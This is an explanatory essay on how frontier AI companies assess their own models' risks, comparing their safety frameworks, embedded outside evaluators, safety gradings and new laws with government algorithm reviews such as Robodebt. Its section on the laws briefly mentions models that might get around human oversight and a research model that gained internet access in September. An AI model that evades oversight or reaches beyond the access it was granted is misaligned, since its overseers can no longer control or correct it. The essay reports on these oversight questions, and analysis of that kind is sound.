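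Another difference is that the feared harms are much rarer and larger. Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times and never sees a particular dangerous action. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the model then carries out 10 million similar tasks, it could take that action up to about 3,000 times. A housing office could correct 3,000 wrong decisions, with some harm to the tenants, but a company can't undo a catastrophe. Testing alone will never be enough for the worst harms, so companies have to rely on arguments about why their safeguards would hold.

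The hit rate of a frontier safety framework is almost impossible to measure, because no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe these frameworks are meant to prevent. A clean record could mean that the framework works or that the company has been lucky. Government algorithms have failed often enough that a researcher can fill in a self-assessment form for several past cases and see whether it would have caught them. False alarms are also hard to count, since a company that adds safeguards to a model it has judged dangerous may never learn whether it needed them.

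AI models also change much faster than government systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company first warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and released it 27 days later, on 3 September. Canada's guide suggests one to three months for a peer review alone. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company learn from its mistakes, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its promises.

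The institutions that assess risk can also change quickly. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as discussed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The companies' case for assessing themselves

The companies have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. Their staff can study a model while it is still in training, examine its internals and change the tests within days. In August, OpenAI's staff introduced stricter controls less than a week after the first worrying results. An outside inspector would have needed access to the model, the skill to test it and the authority to act, and few organisations have all three.

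Secrecy is another reason, because full test results could help criminals use a model for an attack or help a competitor copy it. Anthropic also points out that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company at the front of the industry can pull the others along. If job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become interested in the practice too. Amodei also argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

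This argument may be right about why a careful company should exist, but it doesn't explain why that company should have the final say on its own models. Access and expertise are reasons to let a company run the tests, but much weaker reasons to let it also decide what counts as passing, especially when outsiders can get the same access. METR found the figure of 1.97 in a report that Anthropic's own experts had written.

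The companies partly agree. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI described outside evaluations as a supplement to its own, but it has since invited outsiders to look more closely.

Self-assessment can also lead to drastic action without any outside order. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The loss of the firmer promise in Anthropic's earlier policy matters because a company can also choose to end a voluntary pause.

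### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The arrangements include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

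These evaluators are in a much stronger position than a Canadian peer reviewer, who mostly reads documents the department has chosen. An evaluator with an employee's access can ask an engineer why a test was dropped. At Robodebt's payments department, an evaluator with that access might have seen the email in which someone asked colleagues whether there was "any exposure".

According to Zinner, METR has seen Anthropic's forecasts for future models but can't publish them. Those forecasts are a large part of the evidence that Anthropic has met its threshold for AI research, so the public can't check that conclusion. METR was at least able to say that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, which is more than the Australian Ombudsman managed with Robodebt.

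METR's review also took time, coming out on 5 November, more than two months after the August report. In between, OpenAI released one major model and shelved another. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, which would help but still be too slow for a model that goes from first warning to release in 27 days. An embedded evaluator may be able to object sooner, though only in private.

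The same few organisations also do most of this work. METR reviews Anthropic's reports, has staff inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. It examined four companies' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each company approved which private information could appear. If METR has a blind spot, several companies will share it. METR also depends on these companies for access, which could make it reluctant to criticise them, even if it takes no money from them.

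### Independent gradings of the companies

Outside groups have also graded the companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI. The companies have since rewritten much of what the index graded.

Some of the evidence came from a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent to the companies. OpenAI answered that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. This is useful and probably true, but the graders were again relying on a form that the assessed organisation had filled in.

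Critics who compare successive versions of a framework may be more useful than those who grade it. Frontier Risk showed that Google DeepMind had raised a security standard and added earlier warning levels but left most decisions to internal judgement. In 2025, AI Lab Watch called OpenAI's new framework clearly better than the old one but inadequate, above all on misaligned models. Neither critic could test whether the companies followed their rules.

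### What the laws add

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who raise concerns. Companies therefore face harsher consequences for a false answer than the officials behind Robodebt did, but they still write the thresholds themselves and could comply fully with a framework built on the wrong questions.

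The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside checks. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send their safety documents to the EU's AI Office, which can therefore see material that the public can't. For the riskiest models, signatories are also supposed to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

Both sets of rules may not cover a model that is still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with them, applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. It isn't clear that this would have included the research model that gained internet access in September. The scope rules in New South Wales had a similar gap, but they left out a program because of the kind of software it was, whereas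 these rules may leave out a model because of its stage of development.

Amodei has proposed legislation that would address some of this by requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and by limiting how fast AI could be used to improve itself. It would require Anthropic and its competitors to follow practices that Anthropic can now abandon, which would weaken the company's argument against acting alone.

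Securities law may already have a similar effect. Anthropic's clearest statements about its threshold for AI research appeared in the documents for its planned sale of shares, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.
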